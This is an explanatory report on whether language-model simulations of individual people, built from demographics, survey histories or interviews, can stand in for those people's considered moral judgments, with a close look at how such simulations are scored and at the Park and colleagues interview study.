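# Language-model simulations of individual people as proxies for their considered moral judgments

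## What is being simulated, and what a considered moral judgment is

Suppose a survey interviewer asks a woman whether a doctor may help a terminally ill patient to die, and she says yes. A researcher gives a language model her age, her religion and her answers to forty other questions, and instructs it to answer as she would. The model also says yes. Researchers have made many such comparisons in the past few years, and they can say with some precision how often the model's answer matches the person's.

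It is less clear how useful this agreement is. She may have answered in five seconds, between a question about taxes and one about television. If she had read how assisted dying works where it is legal, talked to a nurse and a priest, and slept on it, she might have said no, or yes with conditions. A simulation that perfectly predicted her quick answer would then be wrong about her considered view. This has some practical importance because several groups have proposed that such simulations stand in for real people in public decisions.

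### Simulated respondents

A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict the next word, and usually trained further to follow instructions. Because the text contains the opinions of many people, one model can produce plausible answers for both a Baptist grandmother and a student in Berlin. Researchers steer the model towards answering as a particular person with a persona prompt, a description of that person placed before the question. Gudiño, Grandi and Hidalgo (2024), in *Large Language Models (LLMs) as Agents for Augmented Democracy*, used prompts that described, for example, a liberal 26-year-old man with a master's degree who lives in Rio de Janeiro. More detailed prompts contain a person's past survey answers or the transcript of a long interview. A model that answers under a persona prompt is a simulated respondent.

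In silicon sampling, a researcher writes persona prompts for a whole synthetic survey sample, usually from demographic attributes, and looks at the totals. *Before You Poll with LLMs* (Wali and Tayyab, 2026) traces the practice to a 2023 study by Lisa Argyle and colleagues and reports that academic and commercial users are now adopting it. A digital twin is a simulated respondent built from one real person's data and checked against that person's answers.

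A silicon sample can match a group's overall answers even if many of its twins misrepresent the individuals they simulate. If 60 of 100 real people approve of assisted dying, and so do 60 of their 100 simulated counterparts, the survey total is exactly right. But the simulations could still be wrong about as many as 80 of the individuals, if 40 of the real approvers were simulated as opponents and all 40 real opponents were simulated as approvers. Such an extreme mismatch is unlikely, but only a person-by-person comparison can rule it out.

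### Considered judgments

The standard account of considered moral judgment comes from the philosopher John Rawls. In *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics* (1951), he asked whether there is a reasonable method for settling conflicts of interest, comparable to the criteria of inductive logic for scientific claims. He proposed looking for principles that would reproduce the verdicts of competent people, so he had to specify which people and which verdicts count.

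Rawls defines a competent judge as someone who has at least normal intelligence, knows the ordinary facts about the world and the particular facts of the case, listens to reasons, tries to allow for personal biases, and can imagine other people's interests as vividly as if they were the judge's own. He deliberately left the judge's moral principles out of the definition. He wanted to support principles by showing that competent judges already apply them, which would be circular if judges counted as competent because they applied those principles.

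He then set seven conditions on the judgment itself:

1. The judge will not suffer for it, for instance through a punishment for deciding one way.
2. The judge does not stand to gain from it in any immediate and personal way.
3. The case involves an actual conflict of interests, which excludes hypothetical cases. Preferably it is also not especially difficult and of a sort that comes up in ordinary life.
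4. A careful inquiry into the facts came first, and everyone concerned had a fair chance to state their side.
5. The judge feels certain of it.
6. It is stable: competent judges at other times and places have decided similar cases the same way.
7. It is intuitive, in the sense that the judge did not reach it by consciously applying an ethical theory.

The woman's answer about assisted dying fails several of these conditions. The question was general and hypothetical, no inquiry preceded it, and nobody put the other side to her. If her own mother is dying, she may fail the second condition as well. The sixth is even harder to meet, because it requires agreement among judges as well as one judge's steadiness over time. Rawls describes a type of case that a third of competent judges decide one way, a third decide the other way, and a third do not know how to decide. He wrote that none of those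 verdicts would be a considered judgment. Thoughtful people disagree about assisted dying, so on a strict reading of the 1951 conditions there may be no considered judgments about it.

Rawls relaxed these requirements in his 1971 book on justice, and most philosophers use the later version. The entry *Reflective Equilibrium* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarizes it as requiring that the person have the ability, the opportunity and the desire to reach a correct decision. In practice this excludes judgments that people make hesitantly, while upset or frightened, or when they stand to gain. Rawls also dropped the requirement that competent judges agree, and in 1974 he added that people have considered judgments at every level of generality, from particular situations up to first principles. A general view on assisted dying can therefore qualify, provided the woman forms it in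 the right conditions. The rest of this report uses "considered judgment" in this later sense.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Joseph Raz objects to excluding hesitant judgments. If the aim is to describe a person's moral capacity, it seems self-defeating to discard some of that person's moral judgments in advance. The weak ones will probably be dropped during reflection, and a few may turn out to deserve support. The dispute matters for simulation because a questionnaire usually records a hesitant yes and a settled yes as the same answer. A model that predicts those answers cannot separate the judgments Rawls would keep from those he would discard unless the researcher also records how sure people were.

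### Reflective equilibrium and extrapolated volition

Moral reflection starts from considered judgments, and Rawls called its end point reflective equilibrium. A person looks for principles that would account for her considered judgments and finds that the two do not quite fit. She rejects some principles, and gives up some judgments when a principle is convincing enough, until her principles and judgments agree. In the narrow version she considers only principles close to what she already thinks, so the process mostly smooths out irregularities in her views. In the wide version she considers every principle to which she might plausibly conform her judgments, together with the arguments for and against each, and her views may change radically. Rawls thought the wide version was the one that matters for moral philosophy, but doubted that anyone could complete it. He also left open whether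 such an equilibrium exists for a given person, whether there is only one, and whether the one she reaches depends on where she began or on the order in which she met the arguments.

That last doubt is a problem for anyone trying to predict the end point. Rawls drew a contrast with astronomy, where nobody can alter the planets' motions because an accurate account of them is ugly. People can change their moral judgments once they see the principles behind them, and may want to even when the principles fit those judgments perfectly. A model could therefore describe the woman's present moral outlook without error and still be wrong about the outlook she would have after reading the description.

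In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) made a related proposal that a very powerful AI should act on what people would want "if we knew more, thought faster" and were more the people they wished to be. In his simplest example, a man asks for box A because he believes it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B. The man's decision is for box A, but his volition, in Yudkowsky's sense, is for box B. Yudkowsky also warned that humans helping a friend should not extrapolate beyond the point where the friend would readily agree.

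### What a proxy has to get right

Someone who wants to use a simulation in place of the woman's considered view relies on a chain of three claims.

- The simulation matches her *stated answer*, which is what she says when an interviewer asks her now, without special reflection.
- Her stated answer is *stable*, so that she would say the same in two weeks' time.
- The stable answer is close to her *reflective answer*, the one she gives or would give after information, argument and time to think.

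A simulation may get a person's answer to a moral question wrong, and even an accurate simulation may not capture her considered judgment. It may reproduce a yes that she would have withdrawn by the end of the month. Or she may have said yes for forty years out of habit, without examining it. In that case the simulation is accurate and her answer is stable, but nobody knows whether she would still say yes after reflection.

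A simulation's errors about what people say also compound the gap between what they say and what they would say on reflection. Take a yes-or-no question and suppose (the figures are invented) that a simulation matches 80% of people's stated answers, that 80% of stated answers match the reflective ones, and that the two kinds of error are unrelated. The simulation then matches the reflective answer in 68% of cases: 64% in which both steps succeed, and 4% in which both fail and the errors cancel. The carry-forward baseline, which repeats each person's own stated answer, would match in 80%. The simulation could beat that baseline only if its mistakes about stated answers tended to fall where reflection would change people's minds, and training a model on stated answers gives no particular reason to expect that.

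There is plenty of evidence for the first claim. In one large study, *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) simulated 1,052 American adults individually. Their best simulations without task-specific training chose the same option as the real person on 72.8% of items from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes. The participants repeated their own answers 79.5% of the time after two weeks. This repeat rate is evidence of how stable the answers are over that period, but it cannot show whether participants would keep them after hearing arguments against them.

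Evidence for the third claim is scarce. Wali and Tayyab observe that current evaluations test whether a simulated respondent holds the right opinion at a single moment, and that no earlier benchmark tested whether it revises that opinion as a human would when given new arguments. Part of the reason must be expense, since testing the claim requires surveying the same people before and after they have really thought about the question. The closest available method is the deliberative poll, which surveys a sample before and after balanced briefing and moderated discussion, but even a well-run one falls far short of wide reflective equilibrium.

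### Proposals to let simulations represent people

The scarcity would matter less if simulations were only a cheap way to pilot questionnaires. Some researchers have a larger role in mind, though they differ widely in how much they would delegate to simulations.

Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues (2025), in *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, used a language model to stand in for participants at one step of a group discussion. In the original procedure, three to five people in the United Kingdom each write an opinion on a political question, such as whether to adopt a universal basic income. A language model acting as mediator drafts a statement that the group might agree on. Each participant then writes a critique of the draft, and the mediator revises it. Jarrett and colleagues kept the human opinions but had a model write the critiques, using the question,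 the participant's own opinion, the draft and sometimes further information about the participant. They fine-tuned the model on examples of this task. Their data covered 1,662 discussions and 2,290 participants, and they tested the model on people and questions that were not in the training data.

They also offer a definition of a good representative. An exact copy of the person is more than anyone needs, because much of what people write makes no difference to the outcome. Matching the person's behaviour one step at a time may on the other hand be too little, since small errors can compound as the exchange goes on. So they compare outcomes. Let π* be the behaviour of the real group, π̃ the behaviour of the group with some or all of its contributions simulated, τ the procedure that turns contributions into an outcome ω, and Q(ω) the list of payoffs that the participants get from that outcome.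 The measure is

$$\max_{\tau,\,Q}\ \mathcal{L}\Big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*,\tau}[Q(\omega)],\ \mathbb{E}_{\tilde\pi,\tau}[Q(\omega)]\Big)$$

where 𝓛 is a distance between the two lists of expected payoffs. At zero, the substitution leaves every participant's expected payoff where it was, for any procedure and any payoffs in the class under study.

Replacing participants' critiques with ones written by fine-tuned models, even for the whole group, lowered the estimated payoffs little or not at all. This result calls for caution because a second model estimated the payoffs, and no participant confirmed that a simulated critique had represented them. The mediator also tended to disregard outlying critiques. When the researchers replaced only one person's critique, an automated rater judged the resulting statements about equally similar to the original, whichever model had written the substitute. By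 this measure, a model can appear to represent someone well because the mediator ignores that person's critique.

Jarrett and colleagues trained their models to mimic what participants wrote, and acknowledge that the models carry over the participants' biases. They present the work as a way to simulate and refine decision procedures before real people use them, and say they do not advocate replacing human accountability with the models. Wali and Tayyab nevertheless cite the paper as a proposal for simulated deliberation in democratic consultation.

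Gudiño and colleagues consider a much larger delegation, "augmented democracy", in which each citizen has a personal software agent that chooses between policy proposals and could eventually vote on the citizen's behalf. Hidalgo presented the idea in a 2018 talk. They argue that parties save voters effort by offering bundles of policies, but force them to take the whole package. An agent could save the same effort and let each citizen have a personal bundle. They distinguish this from electing a machine, which voters have shown little interest in. The "AI Mayor" of Tama, near Tokyo, received 4,013 votes in 2018 and 516 in 2022.

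Their test used 267 volunteers who had made 8,719 choices between pairs of proposals, out of 67 taken from the programmes of Lula and Bolsonaro in Brazil's 2022 presidential election. The researchers fine-tuned six models on half of the participants and predicted the choices of the other half. The best model was right 76.7% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In 21 of 24 comparisons, the models also predicted choices better than a rule that voters on the left always prefer Lula's proposals and conservatives always prefer Bolsonaro's. The choices of a random 5% of participants explained about 30% of the variation in how popular the proposals were with the whole group, and about 75% after a model had filled in choices for additional people.

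Gudiño and colleagues call their agents digital twins, but in the main test of individual choices they gave the models only each person's demographic profile. That is closer to silicon sampling as defined here. They describe the representation as minimalistic and conclude that language models are not ready for a full system of this kind. One reason they give is that a model's choice could depend on which proposal came first. When they swapped the order, consistency was sometimes below 70%.

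Even excellent twins would often predict first impressions rather than considered judgments. The case for delegation is that citizens lack the time to work through dozens of proposals, and people without that time are the least likely to have considered judgments about them. Delegating to an agent also spares them some of the reflection that forming such judgments requires.

More recent proposals extend the idea. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) bases a chapter on the Brazilian study, and *Habermolt* (2026) has the subtitle "Delegating Deliberation to AI Representatives". For *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (2026), 746 people helped draw up a budget for AI safety in three ways: discussing it directly with AI agents, having an agent represent them in a discussion among agents, and giving their input to a single AI system that reasoned alone.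 The second arrangement delegates much more than writing one critique, because the agent has to reproduce both what the person thinks at the outset and how they would respond when another participant makes a good point.

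## How the simulations are built and scored

All of these proposals depend on how much information the model receives about the person it simulates. Researchers have given models anything from no information to the transcript of a two-hour interview. They have also scored the results in several ways, and the same simulation can look excellent by one measure and nearly useless by another.

### From an empty prompt to a fine-tuned model

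Most of the methods combine a persona prompt with one or more questions, their answer options and an instruction to answer as the person described. Park and colleagues told the model to "answer each survey question exactly as this person would", relying only on what it could infer from the material. The sample prompts below are invented, and most describe the woman from the assisted-dying example.

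The simplest prompt contains no information about the person being simulated. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) call this an empty persona in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*. Every simulated respondent gets the same text, so any difference between their answers comes from randomness in how the model runs.

> Answer the following question. Should the law let a doctor help a terminally ill patient to die? Options: yes; no.

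Nobody would choose a model that has no information about a person to represent her, but the number of her answers it gets right is a useful baseline for comparison.

A demographic prompt adds the kind of facts a census or pollster collects. Park and colleagues used five: ideology, party, race, gender and age. Peng and colleagues used fourteen, including religion, income and household size.

> I am a 58-year-old white woman. I am a political moderate and belong to neither party.

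Every woman who fits that description gets the same prompt, so the method cannot distinguish one from another. Most silicon sampling works at this level.

Park and colleagues also asked participants to write a short paragraph about themselves, as they might for a stranger.

> I kept the books for a dairy until I retired. I have three kids and a dog, and I go to Mass most Sundays. I'm shy at first and then you can't shut me up.

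A paragraph in which someone introduces herself to strangers is specific to her, but people tend to leave out the details that matter to a moral question. In Park and colleagues' study, simulations built from these paragraphs predicted survey answers no better than those built from five demographic facts.

A survey history lists the person's answers to other questions.

> How often do you attend religious services? Nearly every week. How much confidence do you have in the medical profession? A great deal. Is it wrong for an unmarried couple to live together? Not wrong at all.

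The histories vary in length. Peng and colleagues used each person's answers to more than 500 questions, roughly 128,000 characters of text. Garzón, Baron and colleagues (2026), in *From Demographics to Survey Anchors*, used about 175 question-and-answer pairs per person from a European survey of people aged 50 and over. They also simulated the same people from seven demographic variables alone. The longer prompts included those seven variables, so any difference between the two versions comes from the additional answers.

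A person's survey history can go into the prompt unchanged, or another model can condense it first. In *Structuring Survey Histories for LLM Digital Twins*, Ye, Deng and Candogan (2026) had a model rewrite each history as a three-part profile covering who the person is and what they believe, how they make decisions, and what they value. They tested the profiles on 100 people from Twin-2K-500, a public dataset of about 2,000 Americans' answers to 500 questions. The profiles raised accuracy over the raw history by about 1.2 percentage points on each of two small models. Most of the gain came from questions about what people would pay for products, and when the researchers weighted the 17 tasks equally, the overall gain remained significant on only one of the models. Letting the condensing model guess more freely at things the person had never said brought no detectable improvement.

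An interview transcript contains stories and reasons in the person's own words.

> When my father was dying I drove over there every night for seven months. By the end he didn't know me. I remember thinking, you wouldn't do this to a dog.

Park and colleagues' participants talked to an automated voice interviewer that followed a script from the American Voices Project, an existing study of Americans' lives. Each scripted question had a time limit, within which a language model decided after every reply whether to ask a follow-up question or move on. Participants spoke about 6,500 words on average. The most detailed prompts contained both the transcript and the survey history, in labelled blocks.

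Fine-tuning changes a model's weights through further training. Park and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B, whose weights anyone can download, on examples that paired the full contents of a participant's richest prompt with that participant's real answers.

> [A 44-year-old man's interview and survey answers.] Should the law let a doctor help a terminally ill patient to die? Target answer: no.

They divided the participants into five groups, trained the model on four and predicted the fifth, then rotated, so that the model never trained on the people it was predicting. But it did train on several hundred other people's answers to the same questions, which the prompted simulations did not have. The trained model is therefore limited as a delegate, because before it could predict answers to a new moral question, somebody would have to ask a sizeable sample of real people that question.

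Park and colleagues used the same training data to build a baseline without a language model. They trained decision trees, a standard statistical method, to predict each survey answer from a person's other answers. The trees were right 57.6% of the time with 25 people's answers to the target question, 69.8% with 200 people's, and 72.6% with about 840 people's.

### Keeping the answer out of the input

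A held-out question is a poor test if the input contains its answer in other words. The American Voices interview includes a question about whether the participant's mother had a paid job for a year or more during the participant's childhood. The General Social Survey has nearly the same item, so a model can find the answer in the interview instead of inferring it.

Park and colleagues paired every survey question with every interview question, making 54,694 pairs. They had a language model flag the pairs that asked for the same information, then checked the flags by hand. An independent coder reviewed 500 pairs, including all those the model had flagged, and found one more duplicate. The team removed 27 of the 177 survey questions, most of them about background facts such as schooling, marital status and religion. If all 177 had been kept, the interview simulations would have scored about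 three points higher.

This screening catches duplicates but can miss other passages that give the answer away. After the removals, a model that read 200 of the transcripts found that a person's interview still contained the answer to about one survey question in ten. If a simulation predicts the woman's view of assisted dying from her story about her father, it has used the interview as intended. But its success is better evidence of how much she disclosed than of how well the model reasons from one part of her outlook to another.

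Survey histories raise the same issue. Park and colleagues tried two rules for what to remove from them. The first removed only the question being predicted, so a model predicting someone's view of premarital sex could see what the same person thought about sex between 14- to 16-year-olds. The second removed the whole block of related questions. The first rule is lenient, and the second may be too strict, since a real delegate would usually have some related answers to work from.

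Another risk, which Peng and colleagues point out, is that a model's training text may include well-known surveys and experiments along with their results. They therefore invited the people their twins simulate back for 19 new studies, which included material written for them.

### Accuracy and its baselines

Exact-match accuracy is the share of questions on which the simulation picks the option that the person picked. For a person *i* who answers *Q* questions,

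$$\text{accuracy}_i=\frac{1}{Q}\sum_{q=1}^{Q}\mathbf{1}[\hat y_{iq}=y_{iq}]$$

where *y* is the person's answer, *ŷ* is the simulation's, and the bracket counts 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. Researchers then average over people. A near miss counts as a full error, so "almost always wrong" is as bad a prediction as "not wrong at all" for someone who said "always wrong".

For answers on a scale, Peng and colleagues use a more forgiving score,

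$$1-\frac{\text{MAD}}{\text{range}}$$

where MAD is the mean absolute deviation, the average distance between the person's answer and the twin's, and the range is the distance between the ends of the scale. If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the score is 1 − 1/6, or 0.83. On a yes-or-no question the two scores coincide.

A simulation can score high on the forgiving measure without telling people apart. Suppose people's answers are spread evenly from 1 to 7 and a simulation answers 4 for everybody. It matches one person in seven exactly, an accuracy of 14%, but scores 0.71 on the forgiving measure. Uniformly random answers scored 0.63 across Peng and colleagues' studies. A score of 0.75 is therefore much less impressive than it sounds.

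Exact-match accuracy needs baselines too. On Park and colleagues' 150 survey questions, random guessing was right 35% of the time. The most-common-answer baseline, which gives everyone the sample's most common answer, was right 59.3% of the time, but it can be computed only after surveying the sample. When the researchers took the most common answers from the public 2022 survey instead, the baseline was right 56.3% of the time on the 132 questions they could compare.

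At the other end is retest agreement. Park and colleagues divide by it to get

$$\text{normalised accuracy}=\frac{\text{simulation's accuracy}}{\text{retest agreement}}$$

A value of 1 means that the simulation matches people's answers as closely as people match their own answers when asked again two weeks later. The score allows for people's inconsistency because a model should not be expected to predict an answer that the person would not repeat.

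A good simulation's accuracy can exceed a person's retest agreement. If someone has a 90% chance of saying yes on any given day, her answers on two days agree 82% of the time (81% for two yeses and 1% for two noes). A simulation that always predicts yes is right 90% of the time, and dividing that by 82% gives a normalised accuracy of about 110%. The result is above 100% because her wavering affects both answers in the retest but only one of the two answers compared when the simulation is scored.

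The larger problem with normalised accuracy is its high baseline. Always predicting the most common answer uses no information about any individual, yet its accuracy of 59.3% becomes 75% when divided by the retest agreement of 79.5%.

### One act and a hundred people

Suppose a survey asks 100 people whether some act is wrong. Eighty say it is, twenty say it is not, and 85% give the same answer when asked again.

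A simulation that answers "wrong" for everyone scores 80%, which gives it a normalised accuracy of 80/85, or 94%. It cannot distinguish between any two people, but a reader who saw only the normalised figure might think it predicted each person's answers almost as well as that person could.

Now suppose that a digital twin scores 82%. Its normalised accuracy is 96%, barely different from the figure for the constant answer. It is more informative to ask how much of the distance between the baseline and retest agreement the twin covers:

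$$\text{share of gap closed}=\frac{\text{twin}-\text{baseline}}{\text{retest}-\text{baseline}}=\frac{82-80}{85-80}=40\%$$

In Park and colleagues' data, demographic prompts had a normalised accuracy of 77%, but by the same calculation they closed only about 5% of the gap on the survey questions.

The share of the gap closed does not distinguish between kinds of error, so two twins can both score 82% while making different mistakes. One might identify two of the twenty dissenters and answer "wrong" for everyone else. Another might identify eleven dissenters but mistake nine of the majority for dissenters. A third might identify fifteen dissenters but score below the baseline because it mistakes seventeen of the majority for dissenters.

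| Simulation | Accuracy | Normalised accuracy | Gap closed | Dissenters found, of 20 | People it calls dissenters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Wrong" for everyone | 80% | 94% | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| Cautious twin | 82% | 96% | 40% | 2 | 2 |
| Balanced twin | 82% | 96% | 40% | 11 | 20 |
| Eager twin | 78% | 92% | −40% | 15 | 32 |

The eager twin has the lowest accuracy of the four, but it may be the most useful to someone who wants to hear from the minority. This matters on moral questions because most people often agree on them, and the interest is in who disagrees.

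The last column matters for survey totals. Peng and colleagues compare totals and spread with two group-level measures. Glass's Δ is the average twin answer minus the average human answer, divided by the standard deviation of the human answers. The second measure is the standard deviation of the twins' answers divided by that of the humans' answers, and a ratio below 1 means that the twins' answers vary too little. If "not wrong" counts as 1 and "wrong" as 0, the cautious twin has a Δ of −0.45 and a ratio of 0.35. The balanced twin has the ideal Δ of 0 and ratio of 1, even though it misclassifies 18 people.

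### Two correlations

Correlation measures how closely two sets of numbers rise and fall together, on a scale from −1 to 1. When a study has many people and many questions, researchers can compute it across people or across questions.

For each question, researchers can correlate the simulated answers with the real ones across people. A high correlation means that the simulation tends to give higher answers for people who gave higher answers themselves. In the example, the correlation is 0.29 for the cautious twin, 0.44 for the balanced one and 0.46 for the eager one. It is undefined for the constant answer, which never varies.

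Researchers can instead correlate the simulation's answers with one person's real answers across questions. Suppose people rate how wrong three acts are from 1 to 7, and typical ratings are 2 for jaywalking, 4 for lying to a friend and 7 for beating a dog. A simulation that gives 2, 4 and 7 for everybody has a correlation of 0.95 with a person who answered 1, 5 and 7, and 0.92 with one who answered 3, 3 and 6. Both correlations are high, even though the simulation used no information about either person, because it reproduces an ordering of the acts that nearly everyone shares.

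The first correlation therefore measures whether the simulation can distinguish between people on a given question, and the second whether it can distinguish between questions for a given person. In Park and colleagues' data, the choice of correlation reverses the ranking of two methods. Their participants played five games with real money, such as deciding how much of $5 to give to a stranger. Across the five games for each person, the average correlation with the real choices was 0.56 for demographic simulations and 0.48 for interview simulations. Across people within each game, it was 0.04 for demographic simulations and 0.11 for interview simulations. The higher correlations across games mostly reflect how well the simulations predict which games draw larger amounts from everyone.

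Peng and colleagues found that their twins' correlation across people averaged about 0.2. They warn against comparing this figure with the much higher ones Park and colleagues reported, which are correlations across questions, and add that social scientists more often want the correlation across people. A delegate who answers many questions for one person also needs the shared ordering, and getting it right is an achievement. But if a stranger's delegate would do equally well on it, success is weak evidence that this delegate represents the woman in particular.

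Peng and colleagues, and later Park and colleagues, tested more directly whether simulations capture individual people by comparing each one's answers with those of a generic simulation given no personal information. If a person's simulation agrees with the generic simulation more often than with that person, the personal data have made too little difference.

### Correcting for unreliable answers

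People's inconsistency lowers any correlation with their answers, however good the simulation. A correction that goes back to the psychologist Charles Spearman estimates what the correlation would be if both sides were measured without error:

$$r_{\text{corrected}}=\frac{r_{xy}}{\sqrt{r_{xx}\,r_{yy}}}$$

Here *r<sub>xy</sub>* is the observed correlation between the simulations and the people, *r<sub>xx</sub>* is the correlation between two runs of the simulation, and *r<sub>yy</sub>* is the correlation between the people's answers on two occasions. On survey questions with ordered options, Park and colleagues' richest simulations had a correlation of 0.64 with participants. Participants' own retest correlation was 0.76, and the simulations barely changed between runs, so the corrected figure is 0.74. (These are latent correlations, which estimate the relation between the continuous leanings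 that are assumed to lie behind people's choice of an option.)

The correction is sound if answers changed between the two occasions because of noise, such as someone misreading an option. On a moral question, some people may have changed their answer because they thought about it in between, and the formula treats both kinds of change alike. The corrected number also refers to an error-free answer that nobody has observed, so it does not measure how often a twin would answer correctly on a person's behalf.

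All of these scores use a single answer from the simulation, so they don't measure how uncertain the prediction was. For 200 participants, Park and colleagues also asked the simulations for a probability on each option and computed the Brier score, the sum of the squared differences between those probabilities and what the person chose. A simulation that puts 55% on the wrong option gets a better score than one that puts 99% on it.

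### Option order, labels and format

A simulated answer can also depend on how the question is laid out. In *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) examined what was then the standard technique, in which a researcher labels the options A, B, C and so on, then reads off the probability the model assigns to each letter as the next word. They applied it to 43 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, using 25 questions from a yearly U.S. Census Bureau survey.

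To separate a preference for an answer from a preference for a letter, they presented each question with its options in many different orders. A model that responds only to content should then pick each letter equally often. With *k* options, they defined

$$\text{A-bias}=P(\text{the model picks the option labelled A})-\frac{1}{k}$$

where the probability is an average over the orders. All of the models had a substantial A-bias, and many of the smaller ones gave nearly the same letter every time. With the options for sex in one order, GPT-2 seemed to represent a population with far too many women, and reversing the order would have suggested the opposite.

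Averaging over the orders removes this bias, but the averaged answers were close to random, particularly for models without instruction training. On average, the models' answers were no closer to the census than to an even split. This undermined earlier claims about whose opinions a model represents, because a model that answers almost at random will seem closest to whichever group is most evenly divided.

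These results do not describe current systems, because the models are several generations old and the researchers asked them census questions without describing a particular person. But the order effects in the Brazilian study of policy choices show that later models have the problem too.

In more recent work, Park and colleagues drop the answer letters and require the model to repeat the text of an option word for word. This removes any bias toward particular letters, but the options still appear in some order. Their simulations gave the same answer about 95% of the time when run again, compared with 80% for the same participants after two weeks. The second run used identical settings, so the 95% figure does not rule out a bias toward the first option. They also tested different instructions in simulations of 64 participants, with and without step-by-step reasoning, and accuracy changed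 by less than 0.2 points. Their fine-tuned model scored about the same when it answered 30 questions per prompt (75.2%) as when it answered five (75.6%).

Researchers can check for order effects by asking each question with its options in several orders and averaging the answers. A yes-or-no question takes two runs, but a question with four options has 24 possible orders, so researchers would normally sample a few. Without this check, a shared preference for the first option would push all the simulated people's answers in the same direction, shifting the survey total and making individuals look more alike than they are.

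Fixed options limit what a twin can express, whatever their order. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues cite research in which models' multiple-choice answers did not consistently match their free-text answers. The woman's considered view may well be "yes, if two doctors agree and she has asked more than once". If a questionnaire offers only yes and no, her answer will be recorded as yes, and a twin that would allow assisted dying on request will receive a perfect score.

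## Simulations built from two-hour interviews

Park and colleagues set out to measure how much a simulation improves when the model has a two-hour interview with the person instead of a few demographic facts. The first version of their paper appeared in 2024. For the November 2026 revision, they reran every simulation on a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, and checked the results for distortions that other researchers had found in simulated samples.

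### The participants and the plan

A recruitment firm drew the participants from an online panel, with quotas for age, gender, race, region, education and party. In the first round each person talked to the voice interviewer, then answered the core questions of the General Social Survey and a 44-item personality questionnaire, played five games for real money and took part in five published psychology experiments. About two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview. They earned $60 for the first round and $30 for the second, plus whatever they won in the games.

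By the firm's count, 1,458 people finished the first round and 1,052 of them finished the second. The study covers only those 1,052, who may be more patient than average. They were also more Democratic and better educated than the quotas specified, and only 2.3% had not finished high school, against a target of 10.6%.

Participants knew that the interviewer was an AI. It asked 99 scripted questions and an average of about 82 follow-ups, based on running notes and the latest part of the conversation. The script begins with about ten minutes on the person's life story, then covers family, neighbourhood, the police, politics, race, health, religion and money, and ends with what the person values most. It has no questions about abortion, the death penalty or assisted dying. Park and colleagues used a script written by other researchers so that they could not tailor it, even by accident, to the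 survey they wanted to predict. In a pilot with 35 interviews, ten of them conducted by humans, simulations predicted survey answers equally well from human and AI interviews.

The team preregistered its main prediction about accuracy, publishing it before the main data collection began. It predicted that simulations built from interviews would beat random guessing, demographic prompts and the short paragraphs that participants wrote about themselves. The prediction held for the survey and for personality but failed for the games. The plan did not include the survey-based and combined simulations, the fine-tuned models or the distortion measures, so the study's best results come from comparisons it had not preregistered. The screening for duplicate questions was also not in the plan, but it worked against the researchers' own hypothesis.

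Three of the authors have since founded a company that sells simulations of this kind, and a fourth holds shares in it. They report that they designed the study, collected the data and ran the first analyses before the company existed.

### How accurate the simulations were

The average participant gave the sample's most common answer to about 89 of the 150 survey questions. A simulation given five demographic facts about a participant matched about 91 of that person's answers. A simulation given the interview matched 104, and one given both the interview and the person's other survey answers matched 109. Participants repeated about 119 of their own answers two weeks later.

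| Prediction from | Exact match | Normalised accuracy | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most common answer | 59.3% | 75% | 0% |
| Self-written paragraph | 59.7% | 75% | 2% |
| Demographics | 60.4% | 76% | 5% |
| Survey history | 69.3% | 87% | 50% |
| Interview | 69.4% | 87% | 50% |
| Interview and survey history | 72.8% | 92% | 67% |
| Fine-tuned model, same input | 75.2% | 95% | 79% |
| The person, two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% | 100% |

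The last two columns are calculated from the first. Park and colleagues instead divide each person's score before averaging, which gives slightly higher normalised values in some rows, such as 77% for demographics and 88% for interviews. The combined simulation's score is about two thirds of the way from the score for a constant answer to the score for a person's own consistency.

Interviews and survey histories performed equally well alone and better together. Fine-tuning added another 2.4 points, but only when the model also had the detailed personal data. With the same training on demographics alone, the model reached 62.2%.

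Park and colleagues also scored the simulations against the answers people gave in the second round. The interview simulations lost about one point and the survey simulations lost 1.6, which put interviews clearly ahead. The combined simulations fell to 70.7%. The paper doesn't explain the difference. Answers from a single sitting may share something temporary, such as a mood or a way of reading the scale, that a model picks up when given the rest of that day's answers. If so, part of the survey simulations' success comes from predicting the effects of that temporary state, which doesn't help someone trying to learn a person's settled view.

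### The 85% figure

The study is best known for a figure in the abstract of its 2024 version, which The Living Library reproduces in *Generative Agent Simulations of 1000 People*. The simulations matched survey answers "85% as accurately as participants replicate their own answers two weeks later". This accuracy is normalised by the participants' own consistency, but The Decoder reported it as a plain accuracy of 85%, which would be higher than the participants' retest agreement. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) points out the difference, and *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) still cites the 85%, correctly worded, as the result for interview-based simulations.

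The 2024 simulations ran on GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. They used the interview transcript and notes that the model had written in the roles of a psychologist, a behavioural economist, a political scientist and a demographer. On the 150 questions that remained after the later screening, these simulations matched 65.6% of people's answers, for a normalised accuracy of 83%. The screening probably accounts for most of the drop from 85%, since it removed questions that the interviewer had asked almost word for word. Simulations that ran on Claude Opus 5.5 without the notes matched 69.4% of answers, for a normalised accuracy of 88%.

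The GPT-4o interview simulations closed only about 31% of the gap between the score from always predicting the most common answer and people's agreement with their own answers on retest. GPT-4o with demographics alone scored 56.2%, about three points worse than always predicting the most common answer. The 85% result was real, but a reader could easily misread it as showing that the simulations had captured most of what distinguishes one person from another.

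In Stanford HAI's *AI Agents Simulate 1052 Individuals' Personalities with Impressive Accuracy*, Park compares the simulations to a good friend, or perhaps a therapist, who can predict how someone would answer. The study did not ask friends or therapists to make predictions, so it does not show whether they would do better than the simulations.

### Personality

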